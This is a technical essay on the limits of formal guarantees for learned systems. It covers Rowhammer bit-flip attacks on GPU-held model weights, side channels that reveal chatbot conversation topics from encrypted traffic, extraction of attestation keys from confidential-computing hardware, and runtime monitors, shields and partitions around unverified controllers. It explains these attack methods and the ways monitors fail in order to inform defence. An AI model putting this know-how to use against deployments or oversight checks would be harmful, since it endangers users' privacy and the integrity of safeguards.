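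Altenbernd and colleagues recompute only suspicious training steps, which they recognise by a sudden change in the size of the weight updates. This check slows training by about 1%. They tested it on three models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, inserting a fault about once every 100 steps. Without the check, the largest model ended with a loss of 3.34 instead of 3.26, and each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. With the check, all three models ended with the same loss as in fault-free training.

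Errors in the queries and keys might not cause a suspicious update. Xia and colleagues therefore repeat those calculations every time, monitor the rest of the forward pass and rescale the gradients so that a flipped bit does less harm. Their method adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Overheads this low give a laboratory spending heavily on a training run little reason to go without any check.

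Recomputation can conflict with a fixed order of execution. Altenbernd and colleagues expect a repeated step to give a different result after a fault, because the hardware distributes the work differently each time. If engineers also fix that distribution, a permanently defective circuit may produce the same wrong number twice. Repeating the step on a second chip avoids this. The fixed order then helps, because healthy chips produce identical results and any difference means that one chip has produced an error.

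### One flipped bit

Errors after training threaten a proof more directly. The verifier analysed the weights in a file, but the chip uses a copy in its memory, and that copy can change. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, in *GPUHammer*, showed that one user of a shared graphics processor can change bits in another user's data. The attack relies on Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which very frequent access to some cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring ones. (Hardware can also leak data without changing it, which the next section covers.)

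"GPUHammer: Rowhammer Attacks on GPU Memories are Practical" reports eight bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card. One of these flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%. Four other classifiers also fell to about 0.1% or below.

The number format explains how one bit can do so much. A 16-bit weight has the value

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + fraction),

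where e is a five-bit number. The top bit of e is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps everything else the neuron adds up. Flips in the fraction changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The attack needs a processor that both users share, with error correction switched off, and it worked only on 16-bit weights. The published figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, but on average eight attempts were enough to destroy almost all of the accuracy. The researchers found no bit flips on the two other cards they tested. Where the attack works, a robustness proof is still true of the classifier's file but no longer applies to the classifier that runs.

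### When error correction isn't enough

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to enable error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each block of data (The Hacker News, 2025). On these cards it can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a different bit, in which case the memory changes a correct bit and reports nothing unusual. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% for machine-learning programs, and error correction also takes up about 6.5% of the memory. This overhead is reasonable, since error correction stopped the attack.

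It did not stop the stronger attack that Lin, Qu and colleagues reported in *GPUThor* in August 2026, which produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction off. The first attack had produced 16. The new attack left 387 blocks with two wrong bits and two blocks with three.

A short calculation shows why more flips defeat error correction. If n flips fall at random among N blocks, about n²/2N blocks receive two. On the most vulnerable card, the researchers found about 94,400 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte, which has 16.8 million blocks of 16 bytes (calculated from the published rates). The formula gives

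94,400² / (2 × 16.8 million) ≈ 265,

and they found 306. For 16 flips per gigabyte, the same formula gives about two double flips in a million gigabytes. Error correction was therefore a good defence against rare, scattered errors. The number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that is 23,600 times as strong produces over 500 million times as many.

With error correction switched on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour during the attack. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. A program can keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stops it, so detecting an error didn't always prevent harm. The researchers also showed that an ordinary user's program could take full control of the host computer despite the error correction.

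NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August, but no patch exists, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, reports that NVIDIA now advises customers not to rely on error correction alone. NVIDIA recommends combining it with isolation, a hardware feature that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. It also recommends watching for unusual numbers of memory errors and reviewing who shares a processor with whom.

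NVIDIA says that isolation can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. This fits most of what Lin and colleagues found, but the takeover still worked with isolation on when it used a triple flip that the memory had miscorrected. They found only one such flip on the A6000 with error correction enabled, so isolation makes the attack much harder but doesn't rule it out.

The four vulnerable cards all use GDDR6 memory. The researchers saw no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with HBM, the memory in data-centre processors such as the A100 and H100. This is reassuring for large training runs, but the result covers only the access patterns they tried. Before GPUThor, error correction on the A6000 also seemed to protect against the patterns that had been tried.

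A lasting fix probably has to come from the hardware. Stronger error-correcting codes can correct more wrong bits per block but need more memory and bandwidth. Newer memory standards include ways to count accesses and refresh threatened cells in time. Until then, cloud providers can give each customer a whole processor, which prevents one customer from disturbing another's data but leaves some capacity idle. The operator of a verified network can also compare a checksum of the weights in memory with a checksum of the weights used in the proof. This would reveal a changed weight at the next comparison, but not a multiplication that went wrong in between.

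## Side channels in encrypted chat and confidential computing

A system can also leak a secret even when every weight and calculation is correct. A proof of secrecy covers only the quantities in its model, such as the content of a message. An attacker who measures something else, such as the message's length or arrival time, can learn the secret even though the proof is still valid.

Chatbots send their answers over TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic to secure websites. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) defines the current standard, which is meant to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and forgery. Researchers have analysed the confidentiality of TLS 1.3 in various formal models.

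The usual definition of secure encryption is a guessing game. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encrypted version of one of them and has to guess which one it is. The encryption is secure if no feasible attack does noticeably better than chance. The messages have to be equally long because most encryption doesn't hide length. In the usual modes of TLS,

size of the encrypted data = size of the original data + a constant.

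*RFC 8446*, the TLS 1.3 standard until July 2026, notes that the protocol doesn't hide the length of the data it sends but lets programs disguise it with extra bytes, called padding.

### Why streamed answers leak

A language model generates its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many chatbots send each token as soon as it is ready. From a streamed answer of 300 tokens, an eavesdropper can learn the lengths of up to 300 messages and the 299 time gaps between them. If the server sent the whole answer at once, the eavesdropper would learn only one length.

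For example, "You should see a doctor" might arrive as pieces of 3, 7, 4, 2 and 7 characters, counting spaces. Many sentences fit this pattern, but a language model can pick out the likely ones. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used such lengths to reconstruct encrypted answers from AI assistants.

TLS guarantees secrecy for the content but not for sizes and timing, and a streaming server makes both depend on the content. Streaming is harmless on a connection that nobody can observe, and TLS works as specified. The leak arises only when the two work together, so a separate review of each could easily miss it.

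### Finding one topic in encrypted traffic

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that an eavesdropper can often recognise the topic of a conversation without reconstructing any text. They imagined someone at an internet provider or on the same Wi-Fi network who wants to know which users ask whether money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of this question with a language model and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing, and tested them on 20 versions of the question not used in training.

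Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or combined them into one score, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing in this test. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

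On a real network, very few people ask about money laundering, so false alarms matter much more. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, recall r and a false-alarm rate f,

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f).

If there is one target conversation for every 10,000 others, a classifier that catches half the targets and raises one false alarm per 10,000 other conversations has a precision of 0.5/1.5, or 33%. McDonald and Bar Or projected 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 models, and at 50% recall for eight of them. For OpenAI's o1-mini, projected precision fell from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50%.

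That drop shows that the test was too small to distinguish an excellent surveillance tool from a rather poor one. According to the formula, a precision of 10.5% corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,340 unrelated conversations. A precision of 100% therefore means no false alarms in about that many, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 1 in 780 at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, and precision at 50% recall would be below 4%.

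McDonald and Bar Or call these figures projections and advise reading them conservatively. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) includes a similar caveat, but its statement that a government could "reliably identify" people who ask about sensitive topics goes further than the test supports. A real eavesdropper could, however, do better than the test by collecting more training data, which improved the attack, or by watching the same person over many conversations.

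### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or informed the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while several others declined or didn't reply. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral does something similar. According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, this padding is on by default and adds a small amount of data, and developers who trust their network can switch it off.

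The table shows how three remedies affected the attack on GPT-4o mini, where they worked unusually badly. McDonald and Bar Or measured padding on Microsoft's live service and simulated the other two remedies.

| Remedy | Attack score without it | Attack score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | A little more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
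| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These seemingly small reductions may matter more when the topic is rare. In the main test, a model with a score of 93.4% had a projected precision of 2.3% at 10% recall. Microsoft no longer considers the attack on its padded service a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or broadly agree, but warn that better attacks could change this.

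Batching removed most of the risk for most of the other models in the simulation, but it isn't dependable. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99%. A server could also send packets of equal size at a constant rate, which protects much better but uses more bandwidth and delays the answer. McDonald and Bar Or also mention NetShaper, a system that shapes packet sizes and timing with a formal privacy guarantee. Its formal model includes these leaking quantities, so people can prove something about them.

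Applications built on top of a model are often harder to fix. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways to deploy a chatbot and found full defences in only one. Its attack recovered an average of about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. The attacker needs access to the same application to collect example conversations and their traffic. Padding requires changing the streaming format, which most companies using someone else's model can't do, and large batches annoy users.

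Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten models for *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud LLM Services*. Their classifiers sorted users' requests into six kinds using only the encrypted answers, and were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The classifiers could also tell which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on from a single agent's traffic, with an accuracy of 66.5% or 78% depending on how the agents were organised. The researchers ran the models on their own server, so these results don't test the commercial providers' fixes.

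Timing can also leak one customer's text to another. Servers save work by storing intermediate results for text they have already processed, so a request that begins with the same text as someone else's gets a faster response. An attacker can send guesses and time the replies. *Mirage* (2026) reports that one such attack succeeded 92.4% of the time in tests on a model with 14 billion parameters. The paper's defence reduced the success rate to at most 0.2% and still let ordinary users share stored results, though a slight timing signal remained for single tokens on larger models.

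### What attestation promises

TLS protects a prompt on its way to the server, but the server's operator can still read it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets up a trusted execution environment, an area of encrypted memory that the operating system can't read. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates three roles, with the cloud provider running the chip, the chip maker securing it, and the customer controlling the data. Nvidia extended confidential computing to graphics processors, so it can cover a whole language model. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), existing AI applications need no changes, but the lack of public detail makes the system hard for outside researchers to analyse.

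Users can't see any of this from a distance, so they rely on attestation, a signed statement about what the machine is running:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code in the protected area.
2. The machine signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip maker has certified.
3. The user's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it expects.
4. If both are right, it sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the protected code can read it.

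The argument has the same form as the stop-sign theorem. If only a genuine, intact protected area can use the signing key, then a valid signature means the expected code is running under protection. The cryptography can show that the signature is valid, but not that the key is still secret.

### Reading a key from the memory bus

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such a key from an Intel server. They built an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of a setup like this at around $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

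The interposer sees only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value. An observer can therefore recognise when a value recurs there without decrypting it, and Chuang and colleagues used this rather than breaking the encryption.

This is enough to recover a signing key. In the common signature scheme ECDSA, a signature on a message with fingerprint z consists of two numbers, r and s, where

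s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n.

Here d is the private key, n is a public constant, and k is a secret number that the program uses only once. Anyone who learns k can solve for the key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n.

To compute r, the program processes k a few bits at a time. It fills a table with one public value for each possible group of bits, then looks up the entry for each group in k. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry. When the program uses an entry, the attacker recognises it and learns those bits of k. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation. They controlled the operating system, so they could place the table on the memory module they were watching. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against an attacker with that control.

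With the key, the researchers could sign false attestations for any machine. They had taken it from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language model's chat interface that passed the checks despite having no protection. A user would have seen a valid attestation while the operator could read every prompt.

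AMD's processors were vulnerable too. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys on them from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though its signing code is constant-time, meaning its running time doesn't depend on the secret. That design closes the timing channel but doesn't stop an observer from recognising encrypted values in memory.

### An attack outside the threat model

A threat model lists the attacks that a product is meant to resist. Intel maintains in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are outside its threat model, and points out that it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces that it plans no mitigations. These exclusions, like those in seL4's proofs, were public before the attack.

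The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards and mainly fears hackers or a compromised operating system. It is much more damaging for someone who uses attestation to avoid trusting the operator, because the operator is usually the one with physical access. A stolen key makes this worse because it can be used to sign for any machine. A user who wants a well-guarded data centre then can't tell from a valid signature alone that the reply came from one.

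Chuang and colleagues demonstrated that a malicious operator could extract secrets from BuilderNet, a blockchain project, and profit from them unnoticed. Flashbots, which works on BuilderNet, replied that it admits only operators in approved cloud environments, where an attacker can't reach the hardware. That is a good defence, but it relies on the cloud companies' physical security and on Flashbots' checks of where the machines are. Networks that let anyone join don't have this defence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers behind WireTap, a similar attack on older memory, advised such networks to stop admitting arbitrary machines.

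Some deployments now verify that a machine is in a secure cloud environment, or accept only listed processors. Intel notes that owners can help by identifying which machines' certificates they hold. However, users have to trust whoever keeps the list, and a network that adopts these checks is no longer open to everyone.

Stronger memory encryption would address the cause. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's earlier technology for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it varied the encryption with every write. Intel gave this up when it moved to servers, to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Newer Intel servers offer an integrity mode that helps against Battering RAM, an attack that redirects memory accesses, but Intel doesn't present it as a defense against an attacker who only reads the traffic. According to Chuang and colleagues,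 Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update, so a fix requires new chips and an encryption method that works at server scale. Even those chips wouldn't stop Whisper Leak, because a chatbot in a protected area still streams its answers over the network.

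## Verified monitors and partitions around unverified software

Engineers who put a learned component into a vehicle need to protect the vehicle from a program that nobody can verify. Confidential computing tries to do the opposite, protecting a program from the machine it runs on. The engineers can add a monitor, which takes over before the program does harm, or a partition, which restricts what the program can reach. The proof then covers the monitor or partition, and it holds whatever the program does.

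### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha published the standard design for such a monitor in 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow verified one and a fast unverified one. The fast program runs first. It can rearrange the items but can't change, add or delete any, and a timer limits how long it may take. A short verified program then checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the time runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead. The result is always correct, no matter what does the first sort, even a person.

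Control systems often don't allow a check like this, because nobody can say whether a single steering command is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture instead requires only that the system can still recover from the command. An unverified advanced controller is normally in charge, and a verified switch hands control to a simple verified fallback while recovery is still possible.

The Boeing 777 similarly has two controllers. The normal one is complex and specific to the aircraft, while the secondary one uses control laws from the older 747. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

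### When to switch

The recoverable set R contains every state from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. A monitor that waits until the system leaves R acts too late. It also checks only at intervals, and the advanced controller may do its worst in between. The advanced controller can therefore stay in charge only if

Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R,

where x is the current state, Δ is the time until the next check, and Reach(x, Δ) contains every state the system could get to by then, whatever the controller orders. If the condition fails, the fallback takes over at once. A system that starts in R then never leaves it, provided the fallback itself stays in R. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, ensure this by using an invariant set as R, which is a set that the fallback never lets the system leave.

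The stop-sign theorem of Fulton and colleagues has this form. The fallback is full braking, and the car can recover if v² ≤ 2b(m − x). Full acceleration for ε seconds raises its speed to v + Aε and moves it forward vε + ½Aε². Substituting the new speed and position into the inequality gives the theorem's condition for accelerating. The same proof therefore covers a neural network that controls the accelerator, as long as a monitor enforces the condition.

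A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, it has to intervene as soon as the obstacle is less than 54.35 m away. With one check a second, this distance rises to 69.4 m. A slower monitor can be just as safe, but it interrupts the advanced controller more often.

Researchers also call such monitors shields or safety filters. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separates the two terms: a shield rejects or replaces an unsafe command, while a safety filter changes it as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter accepts only commands for which

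dh/dt ≥ −αh,

with a constant α > 0, so h may approach zero but can't cross it. For systems where nobody can calculate R in advance, *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) mentions model predictive shielding, which switches to the fallback whenever it can't show that the next action is recoverable.

### What the guarantee still needs

The proof makes no assumption about the advanced controller, but it makes several about everything else:

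- The monitor's estimate of the state is correct, or wrong by no more than a known margin.
- The real system moves as the model predicts.
- The switch happens on time, even if the advanced controller crashes or tries to use the whole processor.
- The fallback is safe in every state in which the switch may invoke it.

Wang and colleagues concentrate on the second assumption. Physical damage can change how a vehicle moves, and the recoverable set for the undamaged vehicle may then be wrong. Their design compares the vehicle's actual motion with the model, and too large a difference also triggers a switch to a fallback that tolerates some damage. The design still assumes that no sensor or actuator fails.

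The first assumption is especially easy to break if the monitor and the controller share a sensor. Suppose the car above has a single distance sensor that reads 10 m too high. At 20 m/s the sensor reads 55 m, so the monitor leaves the controller in charge for another half second, and the controller, which has the same reading, accelerates. But the obstacle is only 45 m away. At the next check the car is travelling at 21 m/s with 34.75 m left, and it needs 44.1 m to stop. The fallback now brakes as hard as it can, and the car hits the obstacle at

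√(21² − 2 · 5 · 34.75) ≈ 9.7 m/s.

With its own accurate sensor, the monitor would have ordered braking no later than the first check, and the car would have stopped 5 m short.

### Learned taxiing with several monitors

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a system of this type that Collins Aerospace and its partners built on a Boeing taxiing platform. A neural network, like TaxiNet, estimates the position of the centre line from camera images. Three monitors make their own estimates of how far the aircraft is from the line:

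- The GPS monitor, which the system prefers, adds up velocity measurements.
- The camera monitor finds the line with conventional edge detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger estimated error.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements and serves as a backup for the other two.

The system uses the best available estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, and orders it to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps the system return to normal taxiing. The researchers used formal specifications to generate the two components that select a monitor and choose the response, along with proofs of their correctness.

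For the demonstration, the designers deliberately trained the network badly. One version saw only morning images in training and had to taxi at 4 p.m., and another saw only afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the design can catch a defective network, but a few chosen defects can't show how often it would miss one. Taxiing also has an unusually good fallback, because the aircraft can stop. A stopped aircraft can block a runway, though, so the designers tried to avoid unnecessary stops.

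The monitors are less independent than they look. Adding up velocities also adds up their errors, so a constant error of 0.1 m/s becomes 6 m after a minute. The camera monitor therefore resets the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. If a line of sealant next to the centre line caused the same error in both the network and the edge detection, the camera monitor could pass that error to the GPS monitor and then to the inertial monitor. All three would then wrongly place the aircraft on the centre line.

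Cofer also asks whether people can always build a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because GPS and a map provide most of the necessary information. Building them is much harder for a car that has to detect pedestrians, because a monitor that misses a pedestrian can't determine that braking is necessary.

The monitor's job is easier again when aircraft must avoid each other. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a later Boeing and Collins demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup each plan a manoeuvre. The monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether they stay far enough apart, and selects a plan. The tests included a deliberately defective network. Separately, researchers using the verifier Marabou found that the collision-avoidance network sometimes failed to turn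 away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor can catch this kind of fault even if nobody has found it beforehand, provided the other aircraft's reported position is right and it flies roughly as predicted.

### Safety filters with the wrong model

Several recent experiments measured what happens when a filter's model is wrong. *ConDR* (2026) tests learned filters in a chase where an evader has to avoid a pursuer. It makes the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same fraction, while the filter keeps using the original speeds. It compares versions trained with safety margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Each version's collision rate held steady until the speed error was about as large as its margin, and then rose. The version without a margin got worse almost immediately. However, as the margin grew, the calculated safe set matched the true one less closely. Engineers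 who can bound the model error can choose the margin accordingly.

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), the researchers lowered the friction between a vehicle and the ground without changing the models, which assumed a friction of 1.0. They compared the planner with and without the filter on 16 obstacle layouts at 4 m/s:

| Actual friction | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Reached goal without filter | Reached goal with filter |
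|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The filter helped more than it hindered, although 16 layouts are too few to establish the size of the benefit (p = 0.07 for safety at the lower friction). When the filter can't meet all its conditions, it can relax them slightly. It relaxed them in 0.16% of steps with the correct friction, but in 1.4% and 1.0% with the wrong friction. Operators could probably use such a rise as a warning that the model no longer fits.

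A filter can also go wrong because of its fallback, so being cautious about the controller doesn't help much if nobody has verified the fallback. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) compares five learned filters in 50 trials. The system violated the safety requirement in 46% of trials without a filter, 2% with the best filter and 22% with the worst. The worst filter was the most cautious. It handed control to its learned fallback too often, and the fallback wasn't always safe.

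Safety filters still fall far short of a guarantee for robots that learn from images and instructions. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a shield reduced collisions from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27% and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.35% to 50.43%. That is a large improvement, but the word "shield" suggests more assurance than a 27% collision rate provides. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends against giving proved, robust and merely measured protection the same safety label.

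### An attacker inside the helicopter

A partition needs much less information than a monitor because it only has to stop a program from reaching things it has no permission to use, not predict where a vehicle is going. The best evidence that partitions work comes from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that tested them on the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

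The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls flight, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. DARPA hired professional testers to attack the original version. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the testers broke into it within an hour through configuration and memory faults in third-party components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

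Boeing engineers then rebuilt the mission computer around seL4:

1. They ran the existing software unchanged in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This alone made nothing safer, because all the software was still together.
2. They split it into several partitions with only the necessary connections between them.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as communication and mission management, in Ivory, a language that rules out many memory errors. The camera software stayed in its own partition with ordinary Linux.
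4. They analysed which attacks the new structure ruled out.

The main theorem behind this is integrity, which means that a program can't change any data unless the access policy allows it to. The theorem requires no assumptions about the program, so it applies equally to camera software, a virus or a neural network. Other proofs show that the policy can't loosen over time and that the system's initial configuration matches the engineers' diagram of partitions and connections.

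To test this, the developers gave the attackers all the code and documentation and full administrator rights in the camera partition, but the attackers couldn't break out of the partition. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

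This is strong evidence for a security claim, stronger than any for the learned monitors above. The testers had already broken the original and had far more access than a real attacker would normally get, and the theorem explains why they failed. Their final report called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and recorded no breach of isolation in the verified components. *seL4* reports that at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, DARPA also invited people to take over a drone based on seL4, and nobody succeeded.

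### What a partition lets through

The attackers could still send false data from the camera partition to the mission manager, because the camera has permission to send data there. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes how this helicopter's camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, so that the helicopter can circle it. A compromised camera could supply the wrong coordinates. A vision network could also supply them by mistake, even if it were perfectly isolated.

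The mission manager validates the camera's data, but Ivory doesn't guarantee that the check is correct. Here a partition and a monitor complement each other. The partition prevents the learned program from tampering with the monitor, a protection Sha lists as a requirement for Simplex, and the monitor restricts what the program can do through its permitted connection.

HACMS also deliberately excluded some threats. Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, and that attackers can always jam the radio. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without proofs like those for the kernel. The team accepted this because only the mission computer communicated with the outside world. The proofs cover the kernel and much of its configuration, but the argument connecting them to the security of the whole helicopter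 is informal.

### What the seL4 proofs leave out

The seL4 proofs rely on the assembly code, startup code and hardware being correct. The seL4 paper also describes a weak point in how the proofs handle the kernel's own use of virtual memory. People had to work out by hand which conditions make this use safe, and the proof checker can't detect whether they missed one.

The assumption about attached devices is a more practical concern for partitions, because a hijacked driver could use a device to overwrite another partition's memory. Engineers can prevent this with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach. But according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, no verification so far covers the IOMMU or debugging interfaces. A partition that controls a device with direct memory access therefore has a weaker guarantee than the integrity theorem suggests.

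The verification also covers only one processor core, and this already affects drones. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, describes a simulated surveillance mission in which Collins ran its autonomy software unmodified in a partition on seL4. The software needs several cores to perform well, but seL4's multicore support was still under development, so Collins used seL4 only for what fitted on one core and left two applications on the simulation computers.

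Simplex needs a fallback that runs on time, but correct behaviour doesn't imply timely behaviour, as Sillitoe (2026) points out in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*. Researchers have separately calculated the longest the seL4 kernel can take. Their original analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing the necessary processor timings, and they have since redone it for open-source RISC-V processors. A newer configuration of seL4 can also limit each program's share of processor time, so an unverified controller can't use up the time the fallback needs. The seL4 project has announced a proof that this configuration is functionally correct on RISC-V.

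Confidentiality is less assured than integrity because the hardware model omits side channels. For example, one program can signal to another through its effect on shared caches. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that common processors lack the instructions to close all such timing channels, though an experimental RISC-V design now has them. On the helicopter, a timing leak wouldn't let the camera software overwrite a command directly. But if the leak revealed the key that authenticates commands, an attacker could send a forged command by radio, and the mission computer would accept it.

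## Language models checked by formal rules

The monitors in the previous section check numbers, such as a distance or a speed. If an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund, a monitor has to compare that promise with the airline's written refund policy. A logic program can't process either text until it is translated into formal statements. In current products, language models do most of this translation.

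The main example is Automated Reasoning checks, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) made generally available in August 2025. AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promises both "provable assurance" and "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". A proof doesn't have an error rate, so the two promises must concern different parts of the system.

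### From a policy document to a verdict

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the steps:

1. A language model translates the policy document, passage by passage, into variables and logical rules.
2. A person can review the rules, either in logic or in structured English, and test them on examples. This step is optional.
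3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P, the facts of the case, and a conclusion C.
4. A solver, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, compares P and C with the policy's rules M.

The solver reports "valid" if C follows from M and P, which it proves by showing that M, P and "not C" can't all be true. It reports "invalid" if M and P rule C out, "satisfiable" if C could be true or false depending on unstated facts, and "impossible" if the premises contradict the rules. If the three translations disagree, the system reports an ambiguity instead of a verdict.

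Only the fourth step is a proof. Language models do the first and third, while the second is left to a person and may be skipped. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, in AWS's manual, likewise says that the translation of an answer "may contain errors", but that the solver's result is right if the translation is. The solver also lists the rules behind each "valid" verdict, so a different prover can repeat the deduction. No similar check exists for the translations, so they are part of the trusted computing base.

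Research systems divide the work in much the same way. In *PL-Guard* (2026), a language model translates a safety policy into rules of probabilistic logic before the chatbot goes into service. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a small program, called a checker, for each rule in a policy. The goal is for every rule to have a checker and for every checker to match its rule on all inputs, which is a good definition of a faithful translation.

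### An employee with exactly one year of service

Suppose a company gives parental leave to full-time employees with more than one year of service, and the language model translates this as "at least one year":

isFullTime and tenureMonths ≥ 12 ⇒ eligible.

An employee who has worked full-time for exactly one year asks the chatbot whether she can take leave, and it answers yes. All three models translate this correctly:

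P: isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 12
C: eligible = true

Because 12 ≥ 12, the rule applies and C follows. The solver reports "valid" with full confidence and cites the rule. The deduction is correct, but the employee isn't entitled to leave. With the right rule, tenureMonths > 12, the solver would have reported "satisfiable", or "invalid" if another rule denied leave to everyone else. The three translations can't reveal the mistake because it is in the policy, and they cover only her question and the answer.

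Slips like this are easy to make. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* contains the reverse error in an example of how to repair a policy. The source document requires "12+ months", but the corrected rule requires more than 12, so the solver wouldn't approve a correct "yes" to an employee with exactly 12 months.

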